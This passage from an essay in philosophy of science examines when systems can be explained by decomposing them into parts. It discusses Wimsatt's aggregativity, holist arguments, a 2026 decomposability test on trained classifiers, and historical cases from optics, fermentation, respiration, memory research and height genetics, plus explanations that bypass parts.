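The strength of the links does not show whether a property of the whole is just the sum of what the parts contribute. In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt (1997) set four conditions for such a property. Rearranging the parts or swapping them for equivalent ones must not change it. Adding or removing parts must change only its amount. Dividing the system in any way and putting it back together must leave the property unchanged. The parts must not help or hinder one another in contributing to it.

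The mass of a bag of rice meets all four conditions. Shuffling the grains doesn't change it, pouring some out reduces it by the mass of the grains removed, and weighing the rice in three bowls and adding the results gives the same total. No grain makes its neighbour heavier. Mass is not perfectly additive at every scale, however, since a helium nucleus has about 0.75 per cent less mass than two protons and two neutrons weighed separately.

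An amplifier circuit is a harder case. Suppose one stage multiplies a voltage by 10 and a second multiplies it by 5. In series they multiply it by 50, in either order. These gains multiply, but they add when engineers measure them in decibels. The stages then contribute 20 and 14, for a total of 34, and a third stage would add its own decibels. So far, gain seems to add up as mass does, provided the stages stay in series.

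Real stages, however, have a maximum output. If the first stage can deliver at most 2 volts and the second at most 10, an input of 0.02 volts still becomes 1 volt in either order. An input of 0.1 volts becomes 5 volts with the first stage in front. With the second stage in front, it becomes 0.5 volts and then only 2, because the first stage can't deliver the 5 volts it should. The order now matters, so the circuit fails the first condition. An engineer who had tested it only with faint signals would have concluded that it met every condition. Wimsatt warned of this kind of mistake in a later paper, writing that approximations, and extrapolation from one set of circumstances to another, can make a system seem more like a sum than it is.

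A property that fails the conditions is emergent in Wimsatt's sense, meaning that it depends on how the parts are organized. He thought the parts could still explain such a property. The heart's pumping is emergent, since reversing a valve stops it, yet the chambers and valves explain it well. It may therefore still be possible to take apart a system with an emergent property, but a list of its parts will not be enough to explain that property.

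### From separable to integrated systems

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson ranked systems by how much each part's behaviour depends on the other parts. At the low end, the parts' contributions simply add up. Further along, the system's organization matters, but each part still behaves according to its own nature, so a researcher can learn what each does in isolation and then work out how they interact. At the far end, in integrated systems, the organization helps determine what the parts do.

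In a passage that Wimsatt quotes, the biologist Richard Levins had drawn a similar distinction between "composed" systems and systems whose parts have evolved together and "are not even obviously separable". One can specify the parts of a composed system completely by studying them in isolation. Each part changes the signal that passes through it but not how the other parts respond, as is true of the amplifier stages.

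To place a system on this range, a researcher can compare how a part behaves alone with how it behaves in the system. The amplifier stage has a gain of 10 on the bench and, for faint signals, the same gain in the circuit. But a piece of future skin becomes nervous tissue if an embryologist moves it early enough to the region of a newt embryo that forms the nervous system. She can't predict what the piece will do there from what it would have done elsewhere.

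### The holist argument

Some philosophers conclude that decomposition fails for highly integrated systems, including the brain. Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism*, calls these philosophers holists and identifies three properties they rely on: what a part does may change with the context, depend on continuous interaction with other parts, or depend on the shape of the whole network.

Feedback makes the second of these easy to see. Take an amplifier with a gain of 100,000 and a wire that returns 1 per cent of the output to be subtracted from the input. The gain of the whole is

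100,000 / (1 + 100,000 × 0.01) ≈ 99.9.

Replacing the amplifier with one half as powerful changes the circuit's gain only to 99.8, but cutting the wire raises it to 100,000. While the wire is connected, the amplifier's strength hardly affects the circuit's gain, and nobody could learn this by testing the amplifier alone.

The philosopher Charles Rathkopf bases his argument on the structure of networks. Congestion at a road junction depends partly on how many of the shortest routes between other places run through it, and that number can't be found by inspecting the junction alone. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein make a related argument about the brain. All three accept that simpler systems can be explained by taking them apart, but they hold that where these properties are present, the explanation comes from equations for the whole system or measures of the whole network.

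Burnston agrees that the three properties refute one view of decomposition, which he calls atomism. On that view, one can state a part's function with minimal reference to the rest of the system, and the functions of the parts explain the whole, never the reverse. He denies that decomposition requires atomism. He argues that it is enough for researchers to be able to say what each part does in a given context, and for different parts to change function in different ways as the context changes.

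The 7 key on an old telephone keypad enters a digit when someone is dialling and P, Q, R or S when they are writing a message. It has no single function across both modes, but within each mode its function is clear and differs from that of the 8 key.

His main example is an area of the visual cortex called MT, which neuroscientists long described as the area for motion. Later experiments found that 94 per cent of its cells also respond selectively to depth. The two kinds of response are statistically independent, and electrically stimulating the area affects animals' judgements of depth. Since nearly all the cells respond to both, MT can't be divided into a motion part and a depth part, each with a single function. But MT's range of functions differs from that of other visual areas.

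Burnston also answers Rathkopf with a memory study in which researchers used a network measure to assign a function to a part of the brain. People learned their way around a virtual town, then recalled either which shops were closer together or which they had visited first. Several brain regions synchronized their activity at 1 to 4 cycles per second when people recalled distance, and at 7 to 10 when they recalled order. The researchers calculated the same kind of network measure that Rathkopf thinks replaces decomposition. The medial temporal lobe was the most central region in both tasks, so they proposed that its function was to coordinate the others.

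That assignment is still a hypothesis. Burnston acknowledges that most of the studies he uses are correlational, although in one experiment on rodents, disrupting the synchrony between two regions impaired memory. Deciding what counts as a context is also difficult. If every new stimulus were a separate context, any system would pass his test. He replies that researchers have to discover how far a function extends, and that MT, for example, represents depth in both still and moving scenes.

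The critics Andreas Hüttemann and Alan Love raise the possibility of a regress. Something has to set the context, and if it lies outside the mechanism, the explanation must expand to include it, and then to include whatever sets that. Burnston accepts that some systems may be so integrated that this expansion has no stopping point, and says that each case has to be checked. His argument therefore shows that complexity alone doesn't rule out decomposition, but leaves open whether a particular system can be decomposed.

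### Whether each part is still clear alone

Descartes wanted each part to be clear by itself, but the functions of the parts that survive the holist argument are clear only after someone has described the context around them. Someone who studies the 7 key without knowing about the two modes can't work out what it is for, and a neuroscientist can't say what MT is representing without knowing what the animal is looking at.

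Near-decomposable systems come closer, but they meet the demand only under certain conditions. The first pair of objects was clear by itself for a few hours, and the amplifier stage for faint signals. Engineers are used to such limits. A transistor's data sheet gives its properties at a stated temperature and voltage, and nobody thinks the transistor is unclear for that reason. It seems reasonable to ask that a part be clear under stated conditions, and to drop the stronger demand for all but the simplest systems.

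A system is harder to understand as a whole when its parts do different things in different contexts. Burnston cites a review which found that the average area of the cortex takes part in at least nine kinds of task. A system of ten parts with one function each needs ten descriptions. If each part had a different function in each of nine contexts, the system would need ninety, plus an explanation of what switches it between contexts.

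### A test on trained classifiers

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to check whether a trained network can be split into smaller components. They considered classifiers, which score each possible category and choose the highest-scoring one. A classifier passes their test if a set of smaller components, one per category, can replace it and together make the same decisions.

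They set two requirements. The first concerns inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change would alter the chosen category. A decomposition could agree with the original on easy inputs and still differ from it on these. In practice Lee and colleagues took the 20 per cent of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest scores, and allowed the components to disagree with the original on at most 10 per cent of them. The second requirement is that the components be distinct. If *S*ᵢ and *S*ⱼ are the sets of units, such as neurons, that two components use, their overlap is

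|*S*ᵢ ∩ *S*ⱼ| / |*S*ᵢ ∪ *S*ⱼ|,

the number of units they share divided by the number that either uses. This could be at most 0.5 for any two components, and each component had to be at least 30 per cent smaller than the original. Without this second requirement, a set of identical copies of the network would pass.

To find the components, they left the weights unchanged and trained a mask for each category that kept half the units and removed the rest. The training data included inputs they had moved close to a boundary. They applied the method to a small version of BERT, an older language model, on two tasks, and to two image networks on one task.

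| Network and task | Disagreement near boundaries | Largest overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, encyclopedia entries in 14 categories | 5.2% | 0.36 | passes |
| BERT-small, news articles in 4 categories | 21.3% | 0.40 | fails |
| ResNet-34, small photographs in 10 categories | above the limit | within the limit | fails |
| DeiT-small, the same photographs | above the limit | within the limit | fails |

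Other ways of removing units from the encyclopedia model show why both requirements are needed. The results of one method differed from the original model's on only 1 per cent of the boundary cases, but its components overlapped by 0.99, so it had found nearly the same network 14 times. The results of another method, which removed whole neurons that seemed unimportant, differed on 35 per cent, and its components still overlapped by 0.87.

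Lee and colleagues conclude that language models of this type can largely be decomposed and that image networks are harder to decompose. A pass on one of two language tasks is weak support for the first claim. The second rests on a single set of photographs, and they give no figures for the image networks. The result may also depend on the method, although they regard it as a property of the network. When they started the masks from the sizes of the weights instead of from equal values, the encyclopedia model failed too, with 12.7 per cent disagreement and an overlap of 0.92. A failure may therefore mean only that the search missed an existing decomposition.

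Passing this test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because two randomly chosen halves of a network would overlap by about a third, close to the 0.36 found here. The fourteen components are each half the size of the original network, so together they contain seven times as many units as it does, counting repeats. They differ enough that they are not copies of one another, but they share too many units to be separate parts.

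Each component is also unclear by itself. The component for a given category takes in a whole text and outputs a score, and how it computes that score is as obscure as it was in the full network. To find out, someone would have to divide the component again, into pieces much smaller than a category, as researchers do with language models.

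## What scientists found when they looked for parts

Scientists in older fields have also wondered, sometimes for decades, whether they had failed to find a system's parts because it had none. Those studying light, fermentation, respiration and memory began by dividing the system in a way that was wrong or incomplete. They made progress by revising the parts, or by discovering that the arrangement of the parts explained what no single part could. Geneticists studying human height instead found thousands of parts, then disagreed about how much the list explains.

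### White light

Descartes designed his lens as if all light bent alike, using a single number *n* for each kind of glass. In *A Letter of Mr. Isaac Newton* (1672), Newton described experiments showing that one number is not enough.

In 1666 Newton let sunlight into a dark room through a quarter-inch hole and passed it through a prism onto a wall 22 feet away. By the accepted law of refraction, the image should have been round, like the sun. Instead he saw a band of colours 13¼ inches long and 2⅝ inches wide. The width matched the sun's apparent diameter, about half a degree, but the length was more than five times the width.

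Newton first looked for a fault in the set-up. Changing the size of the hole or the thickness of the glass made no difference. A second prism, placed the opposite way round, brought the light back into a round patch, so irregularities in the glass could not have been scattering the rays. He also checked whether the rays curved after leaving the prism, as a sliced tennis ball does, and found that they did not.

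For the experiment he called crucial, Newton set up two boards 12 feet apart, each with a small hole, so that only a narrow part of the spectrum could pass through both and reach a second prism. He could choose which part by turning the first prism. The light bent most by the first prism was also bent most by the second. The first prism had therefore separated rays that already differed. Newton added that once he had separated a colour well, no prism, coloured glass or reflecting surface could change it into another.

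He also put the parts back together. He used a lens to gather the colours from the prism, and they made white on a sheet of paper held where they met. When he moved the paper farther away, the colours separated again in reverse order. When he blocked one of them at the lens, the white turned into a colour.

Newton's measurements imply that the refractive index *n* was about 1.545 for the red end of the spectrum and 1.568 for the violet end, so an elliptical lens that focuses red light perfectly leaves violet light out of focus. He calculated that this difference spreads each point of an image into a disc about a fiftieth as wide as the lens, or 2 millimetres for a lens 10 centimetres across. He stopped grinding lenses in special shapes and built a telescope with a mirror, which reflects every colour at the same angle.

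Johann Wolfgang von Goethe attacked this theory in his *Theory of Colours* (1810), but he was mostly trying to explain colours as people see them. Newton had declined to guess how light "produceth in our minds the Phantasms of Colours". In one of Goethe's observations, a candle at dusk casts a pencil's shadow on a sheet of white paper. The shadow, which daylight reaches but candlelight does not, looks vivid blue. Much of that blue comes from contrast with the yellowish paper around it, so analysing only the rays from the shadow would not account for it.

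Goethe's own physics was poor. He looked at a white wall through a prism, expected colours, saw them only along the edges, and concluded that colour arises where light meets darkness. But Newton's theory also predicts colours only along the edges. Each point on the wall produces a small spectrum, and away from the edges these spectra overlap and recombine into white. Wittgenstein, who sympathized with Goethe's way of ordering colours, admitted that nobody could predict anything with Goethe's theory.

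Newton's rays don't fully explain the colours people see, either. A phone screen makes yellow from red and green light, and white from red, green and blue, although Newton reported that scarlet and green light do not make yellow and that white requires all the colours of the spectrum. The human eye has three kinds of colour receptor, and light looks yellow if it stimulates them in roughly the proportions that pure yellow light would. Rays are the right parts for explaining a prism or a telescope, but explaining what someone sees also requires the receptors and an account of how the visual system compares neighbouring patches.

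### Fermentation

By the 1860s Louis Pasteur had persuaded most chemists that sugar ferments into alcohol and carbon dioxide only in the presence of living yeast. Others suspected that a single substance inside the yeast was responsible, but nobody could extract it. In 1846 a researcher in Berlin had crushed yeast under a glass roller, spending an hour on each gram, but the pulp gave off no gas.

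In *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* (1897), Buchner reported a better way to open the cells. He ground a kilogram of brewer's yeast with sand and a powdery earth, squeezed the paste at 400 to 500 atmospheres, and obtained half a litre of clear yellow juice. When he added cane sugar, the mixture began to give off carbon dioxide within an hour and continued for days.

Surviving yeast cells might have caused this, so he checked for them. The juice still fermented sugar after he saturated the mixture with chloroform, and after he passed the juice through a filter that holds back all yeast cells. Like living yeast, it fermented glucose, fructose and maltose but not lactose.

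Buchner concluded that the active agent was a dissolved substance, "undoubtedly a protein", and named it zymase. His experiment is good evidence that fermentation does not need a living cell, but it does not show that one substance is responsible. He had squeezed out more than half the contents of the cells, and any combination of those contents could have caused the fermentation. Naming the agent also did not explain how sugar becomes alcohol.

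Ten years later, in his Nobel lecture, *Cell-free fermentation*, Buchner (1907) admitted that he had not managed to isolate zymase. The methods he tried mainly destroyed its activity. He now suspected that there were two enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions), one turning sugar into lactic acid and the other splitting lactic acid into alcohol and carbon dioxide.

In London, Arthur Harden and William Young had made the idea of a single agent even harder to defend. They forced the juice through a gelatine filter, which separated it into two portions. Neither portion affected sugar alone, but together they fermented it. Boiled juice, which cannot ferment sugar by itself, greatly strengthened fresh juice. Buchner found that it could also revive juice that had stopped working after four days, sometimes to double its former strength. He told his audience that "every step we take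 at present leads to fresh complications."

According to the review *The vast landscape of carbohydrate fermentation in prokaryotes*, biochemists then spent several decades purifying the enzymes responsible. *The return of metabolism* (Grüning, Agostini and colleagues, 2025) describes the main part of what they found, a chain of ten reactions, each with its own enzyme, that converts one molecule of glucose into two of pyruvate. In yeast, two more enzymes convert the pyruvate into carbon dioxide and alcohol. Buchner had taken lactic acid for the intermediate, but it is not on this route. Muscle cells make it from pyruvate when short of oxygen.

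The chain also explains what happened at the gelatine filter. One of the ten reactions needs a small molecule called NAD⁺ to take electrons from a fragment of the sugar. The last reaction, which makes the alcohol, uses up those electrons so that the NAD⁺ can be used again. NAD⁺ and other small molecules passed through the filter, but the enzymes were too large, so neither portion had everything the chain needs.

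Biochemists can study each of these enzymes in a test tube, so fermentation is well short of the integrated end of Bechtel and Richardson's range. But an enzyme's speed in the cell may depend on the rest of the system. The third enzyme uses ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for most of a cell's work. Yet Grüning and colleagues explain that a high concentration of ATP slows this enzyme, while AMP, which accumulates when energy is short, speeds it up. Someone who tested the enzyme at a single concentration of ATP would miss its role in controlling the speed of the whole chain.

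### Respiration

The ten-step chain consumes two molecules of ATP and makes four, a net gain of two per molecule of glucose. Cells that use oxygen make many more by respiration. They take electrons from food, pass them along a series of proteins to oxygen, and use the energy this releases to make ATP by attaching phosphate to a molecule called ADP.

Biochemists knew that in fermentation a fragment of the sugar carries a phosphate and passes it directly to ADP. They reasonably expected respiration to work the same way, so they looked for the molecule that carried the phosphate. As *Energy and Redox Homeostasis in Tumor Cells* recounts, they called this unknown intermediate "X" and for a while thought it was phosphohistidine, but they failed to identify it.

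In 1961 Peter Mitchell proposed that X did not exist. On his account, the proteins that pass the electrons along also pump protons (hydrogen ions) across the membrane they sit in. The membrane is closed and lets few protons leak back, so a difference in charge and acidity builds up between its two sides. Protons flowing back across the membrane supply the energy to make ATP.

At room temperature, the force on the protons, in millivolts, is approximately

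Δ*p* = Δ*ψ* + 59 ΔpH,

where Δ*ψ* is the voltage across the membrane and ΔpH is the difference in acidity, both taken as positive when they push protons back across. With 150 millivolts and a difference of 0.5, the total is about 180 millivolts. A mole of protons crossing the membrane then releases about 17 kilojoules. Making a mole of ATP under the conditions in a cell takes roughly 50 kilojoules, so each molecule of ATP needs about three protons. This also accounts for a fact that had been awkward for the search for X, namely that damaging the membrane stopped ATP production even when the proteins were still present.

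In 1966 André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe tested the idea on chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis and make ATP in a similar way. They soaked the chloroplasts in acid and then moved them quickly to an alkaline solution, all in the dark, so light was not supplying the energy. According to *An update of the chemiosmotic theory*, the sudden difference in acidity across the membranes was enough to produce ATP. But a defender of X could still say that the difference in acidity had worked by creating X inside the chloroplasts.

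This reply was harder to make about a much simpler system. Oesterhelt and Stoeckenius (1973), in *Functions of a New Photoreceptor Membrane*, had studied a salt-loving microbe with patches of purple membrane that contain only one protein. In light, starved cells with these patches pumped protons out, though they had no other apparent source of energy. In 1974 Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius made small bubbles from plant lipids and put the purple membrane and the ATP-making enzyme from cow hearts into their walls. When they shone light on the bubbles, protons moved inwards and the enzyme made ATP.

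The bubbles contained no chain of respiratory proteins to produce X. A microbe's light-driven pump and a cow enzyme were also very unlikely to share a special chemical intermediate. If Mitchell was right, though, any proton pump should work. The experiment is an unusually clear case of recomposition, since a pump and an enzyme in the wall of a closed bubble were enough to make ATP.

Mitchell had not identified all the parts, and in 1961 he attributed ATP production to the membrane as a whole. In 1966 Yasuo Kagawa and Racker traced it to small spheres attached to the membrane, which are part of the enzyme biochemists now call ATP synthase. Biochemists still disagree about the route protons take between the pumps and this enzyme. But the explanation they accept depends on how the molecules are arranged as well as on the molecules themselves. If someone tears the bubbles open, all the molecules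 are still there, but protons can no longer accumulate on one side and ATP production stops.

### Memory

Around 1800 the physician Franz Joseph Gall divided the mind into 27 faculties and assigned each to its own organ in the brain. He believed that a large organ made a bump in the skull, so he felt people's heads and collected cases that fit his theory. He placed memory for words behind the eyes because his schoolmates who memorized easily had bulging eyes.

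In the 1820s Pierre Flourens tested such claims by removing parts of the brains of birds and other animals. He found distinct roles for the cerebellum and the brainstem. But as he cut away more of the cerebral hemispheres, the animals' abilities seemed to decline together, and he concluded that the hemispheres worked as a whole. In 1861 Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had understood speech but for years could say little except "tan". The damage was in the left frontal lobe, and similar cases followed. Many physicians concluded that Gall had been right to look for locations, even though his list of faculties and his method of reading skull bumps were worthless.

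In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologist Karl Lashley looked for where a rat's brain stores what the rat has learned about a maze. He trained rats, destroyed parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and tested them again. The rats made more errors the more cortex he destroyed, but it hardly mattered which part he chose. Cutting the connections between areas of cortex in other rats had little effect. *In Search of the Engram* (1950) gives his conclusion that an engram, the physical trace of a memory, has no isolated location.

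This conclusion did not follow from his results. Suppose a memory depends on 1,000 cells scattered evenly through the cortex. Destroying any tenth of the cortex would kill about 100 of them, and destroying half would kill about 500. The damage would then depend on how much tissue Lashley removed and not on where it was, as he found, even though the memory would have 1,000 definite locations. The maze was also a poor choice of task. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and the feel of its own movements, so if it loses one it can use the others.

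Scientists looking for the location of memory also had to revise what they meant by memory. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events, yet he learned to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and improved from day to day without remembering that he had practised. The word "memory" covered at least two abilities, and scientists could not have found a single location for both.

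Neuroscientists can now select cells by their activity during learning, as well as by their location. In 2009 Sheena Josselyn's group in Toronto gave some cells in the mouse amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, extra amounts of a protein that makes cells more likely to help store a memory. The mice then learned to fear a sound. When the researchers killed those cells, the mice lost most of their fear of the sound. Killing a similar number of other cells in the region did not have this effect.

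In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT ran the opposite test. They altered mice so that light could later activate the hippocampal cells that had been active during a shock. When the researchers put the mice in a box where they had never been shocked and shone light on those cells, the mice froze as if afraid.

These experiments suggest that a memory is located in a scattered set of cells, whose neighbours may belong to other memories. Later work in mice found cells for a single fear memory in many brain regions, and activating the cells in several regions together produced stronger recall than activating those in just one. Lashley was right that no single region holds the whole memory, but wrong to take this as evidence that a search for its parts would fail.

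Even a complete list of the cells may not explain how they store anything. In 2015 Tonegawa's group trained mice and immediately gave them a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The next day the mice showed little fear in the box where they had received the shock, and the connections onto the selected cells had not strengthened as they normally do. Shining light on those cells still made the mice freeze. The researchers proposed that the memory lies in which cells are connected to which, and a list of the cells alone would leave that out.

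### Human height

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 80 per cent of the variation in height in a well-nourished population. To find the differences responsible, geneticists compare people's DNA at many positions where it commonly varies. At each position, they test whether people with one version are taller on average than people with the other.

Loïc Yengo and colleagues (2022), in *A Saturated Map of Common Genetic Variants Associated with Human Height*, analysed data from 5.4 million people. They found 12,111 variants associated with height, in 7,209 stretches of DNA that together cover about 21 per cent of the genome. To predict someone's height, they add up the variants' estimated effects:

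score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₁₂₁₁₁*x*₁₂₁₁₁,

where *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the person has (0, 1 or 2) and *β* is the estimated effect of one copy. The score accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10 to 20 per cent in people of other ancestries. One reason for the gap is that many of the variants have no effect of their own. They are usually inherited together with a nearby variant that does, and which variants go together differs between populations.

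A score that accounts for 40 per cent of the variance predicts a person's height only roughly. Among adults of one sex, heights typically have a standard deviation of about 6.5 centimetres. Among those with the same score, the standard deviation is still 6.5 × √0.6, or about 5 centimetres. If all 12,111 variants contributed equally and half of all chromosomes carried each one, a single copy of a variant would change a person's height by about half a millimetre.

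Critics doubt that such a list explains height. In 2009, when geneticists had found only a few dozen of these variants, David Goldstein warned that if the number needed was enormous, genetics would implicate so many genes that it would single out none of them. In 2017, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height. They proposed that the number is so large because genes influence one another so widely that almost any gene active in the relevant tissues has some effect. In their view, a smaller set of core genes acts on growth directly, and most of the variants affect height only through long chains of influence on those genes. Other geneticists replied that nobody had shown that such a core exists for most traits.

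The list also concerns only variance, the differences between people, while its critics sometimes have a broader question in mind. A gene that every child needs to grow contributes nothing to variance if everyone has the same version. Achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, results from a change in a single gene and reduces adult height by about 45 centimetres. It accounts for only roughly 0.2 per cent of the variance because it affects about one birth in 25,000, yet biologists have learned a great deal from it about how bones lengthen.

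The list does partly explain why one person is taller than another, since many small effects add up. But geneticists can sometimes explain patterns in height without it. In 1918 Ronald Fisher explained why heights form a bell curve, and why relatives resemble one another, by assuming a large number of small inherited factors without identifying any of them.

An explanation of how a child grows has to describe the plates of cartilage near the ends of growing bones, the hormones that act on them, and the order in which cells there divide, enlarge and turn into bone. The sum of the variants' effects doesn't describe any of this. The variants do help biologists locate the mechanisms involved, because they cluster near genes in which rare mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. But Yengo and colleagues found that much smaller samples were enough to identify the relevant biological pathways.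 Including millions more people made the list of variants longer and the predictions better, but added less to what biologists knew about growth.

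## Explaining a system without taking it apart

Fisher's explanation of the bell curve works because a sum of many small, independent effects is roughly bell-shaped whatever the effects are. Philosophers have collected other explanations that need little or no detail about a system's parts, and some argue that more detail would make the explanations worse.

### A peg and seven bridges

In a 1975 essay, Hilary Putnam described a board with two holes, a circle one inch across and a square with one-inch sides. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch edges goes through the square hole but not the round one. The diagonal of the peg's face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, so its corners can't fit inside the circle. Tilting the peg doesn't help, because its centre would still have to pass through the plane of the board, and any flat cut through the centre of a cube has at least the area of a face. The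 peg's face has an area of 0.88 square inches, and the round hole has only 0.79.

Someone could instead list the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, and derive from the laws of physics that the peg never passes through the round hole. Putnam thought this was either a terrible explanation or not an explanation at all. The relevant fact would be lost among roughly 10²⁴ others, and the derivation would apply only to that peg. The geometrical explanation applies to both wooden and brass pegs, and shows that a peg with edges under 0.707 inches would fit.

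Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that the long derivation does explain the result, and that preferring the short one reflects our interests. He may be right that it counts as an explanation, but someone who had only the long derivation still couldn't tell whether a brass peg would get stuck too. However, the geometric explanation works only if the peg and the board are rigid. A soft rubber peg could squeeze through, and explaining why rubber is softer than wood requires describing their molecules.

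Leonhard Euler's explanation of a puzzle about Königsberg in the 1730s depends on how the parts of the town were connected. The puzzle was whether a single walk could cross each of the town's seven bridges exactly once. The river divided the town into four landmasses, a central island with five bridges and three others with three each. A walker who passes through a landmass uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so the walk must start or end at any landmass with an odd number of bridges. The walk is therefore possible only if at most two landmasses have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did.

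One could also prove this by checking that all 5,040 orders of crossing the seven bridges fail. Unlike Euler's count, that wouldn't show what would have to change for a walk to be possible. In the Second World War, bombing destroyed two bridges, one from the central island to each bank. This left each bank with two bridges and the other two landmasses with three each, so a walk across all five remaining bridges became possible.

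Euler divided the town into parts, but he only needed to know what each part was joined to. Studying a landmass by itself, as Descartes recommended, would not have helped.

### Fluids near the critical point

In a sealed container of liquid and vapour, heating makes the liquid less dense and the vapour denser, until at a critical temperature they become the same. This happens at about 374 °C for water and 17 °C for xenon. Just below that temperature, the difference between the two densities is proportional to

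(1 − *T*/*T*_c)^*β*,

where *T* is the temperature measured from absolute zero, *T*_c is its critical value, and *β* is about 0.326. Moving ten times closer to the critical temperature therefore shrinks the difference to 47 per cent of what it was, in water as in xenon. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim showed that data for eight substances, including neon, oxygen and methane, fell on nearly the same curve once he had scaled each by its own critical values. Some magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent.

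In the early 1970s physicists used a method called the renormalization group to explain why water and xenon behave the same way near the critical point, which no study of xenon atoms could explain. Near that point, patches of higher and lower density form at every size, from a few molecules up to lengths that scatter visible light, so the fluid turns milky. A physicist can divide the fluid into small blocks, replace each block with its average, and work out how the blocks affect one another, then repeat the process with blocks of blocks. With each round, the details of the forces between molecules matter less, and descriptions that began very differently approach the same one. For fluids like these, *β* depends only on the number of dimensions of space and the fact that the varying quantity, density, is a single number.

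A very crude model therefore gives the right exponent. It is a three-dimensional grid whose cells are either full or empty, and neighbouring full cells attract each other. Real molecules don't sit on a grid, but Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that such "minimal models" are still explanatory. In their view, the models explain because physicists can show that the differences between the grid and a real fluid don't affect the behaviour in question, not because the models are accurate likenesses. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* uses the physicists' term "universality class" for a set of systems that behave alike despite possibly drastic physical differences.

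Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that this account misses an asymmetry. The grid and xenon belong to the same class, but the grid seems to explain xenon's behaviour and not the reverse. He also argues that the account may reduce to the view it opposes, that a model explains by sharing the relevant features of its target. The grid and xenon do share three dimensions and a single varying quantity. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) adds that the renormalization group can't by itself answer the questions that Batterman and Rice say an explanation must answer, including why such different fluids share those features.

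These objections are about why the explanation works and do not dispute the physics. Near the critical point, patches of every size affect one another, so the system cannot be divided into nearly separate groups. The case shows that such a system can still be explained. It also shows that omitting detail is risky. The van der Waals equation, an older model of fluids, ignores the patches and gives an exponent of 1/2, so it predicts that the difference in density will shrink to 32 per cent instead of 47 per cent.

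### The joint activity of a network

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at the next step, so it can hold information over time. The smallest example is a single unit whose activation *x* changes at each step to

tanh(2*x*),

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A fixed point is a value that this update leaves unchanged, and here there are three: 0, 0.957 and −0.957. A unit that starts at 0.3 goes to 0.54, 0.79 and 0.92 on its way to 0.957. One that starts anywhere below zero ends at −0.957. The unit can therefore remember one yes-or-no fact. An input that pushes the activation across zero changes the memory, and the effect of a smaller one fades.

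In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak used the same idea on large networks. They trained one network to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three channels had been positive or negative, then searched by computer for states in which the network would hardly change. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three signs, arranged like the corners of a cube. They also found unstable points between them, which the network passed near when a pulse switched it from one memory to another. This explains the network's memory through the joint activity of all its units, without giving any single unit a function.

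Valerio Mante and colleagues applied the method to a question about the brain in the same year. Monkeys saw moving, coloured dots and a cue to report either the dots' direction or their colour. Many cells in the frontal cortex responded to mixtures of motion, colour, cue and choice, so they could not be sorted into motion cells and colour cells. Evidence the monkeys were supposed to ignore also reached this region but had little effect on their choices.

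The researchers trained a recurrent network on the same task. For each cue, it had a row of nearly fixed points that formed a line, with a choice at either end. Evidence knocked the network's state off this line, and the state then settled back at a new place on it. In an idealized version, the movement along the line is

*s*₁*m* + *s*₂*c*,

where *m* and *c* are the sizes of the pushes from motion and colour, and the cue sets *s*₁ and *s*₂. When the cue is for motion, *s*₁ is close to 1 and *s*₂ close to 0, so pushes of 0.2 from motion and −0.5 from colour leave the state 0.2 farther along. The colour evidence disturbs the network for a moment and then has no lasting effect.

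Later studies have again explained networks partly by their parts. In 2022 Alexis Dubreuil and colleagues reported that networks could do simple tasks without distinct groups of units, but needed such groups for tasks with changing rules. In 2024 Laura Driscoll and colleagues found that networks trained on many tasks reused the same few arrangements of fixed points, and that silencing a particular cluster of units harmed the tasks that relied on a particular arrangement. Marino Pagan and colleagues showed that other networks could solve a task like Mante's in different ways, and that individual rats also seemed to differ in how they solved it. Finding fixed points in a trained network therefore provides only a hypothesis about what happens in an animal.

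### The mechanists' reply

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism behind it. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, or to their activities, properties or organization, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. Without this mapping, they argued, a model only redescribes the phenomenon, even if it predicts it well.

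One of their cases concerns people who wag their two index fingers in alternation. As they speed up, they suddenly find themselves moving both fingers together. In the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of this switch, *φ* is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, and it changes at the rate

d*φ*/d*t* = −*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*.

Alternation (*φ* = 180°) is stable only while *b*/*a* is greater than 1/4. Faster movement corresponds to a lower ratio, and once the ratio falls below 1/4, the fingers switch to moving together. The model predicts this switch well, but *φ* describes the behaviour itself, and *a* and *b* do not stand for anything known in the nervous system.

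Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that the mechanists' framework can't accommodate every explanatory model in neuroscience. Her example is nerve cells that start firing at a very low rate once the current into them passes a threshold. Just above the threshold, the firing rate grows with the square root of the excess current, so quadrupling the excess doubles the rate. Cells with different sets of channels behave this way, and mathematicians can reduce detailed models of them to a single simple one. Ross thinks this simple model explains what the cells have in common, the same way Batterman's minimal models do.

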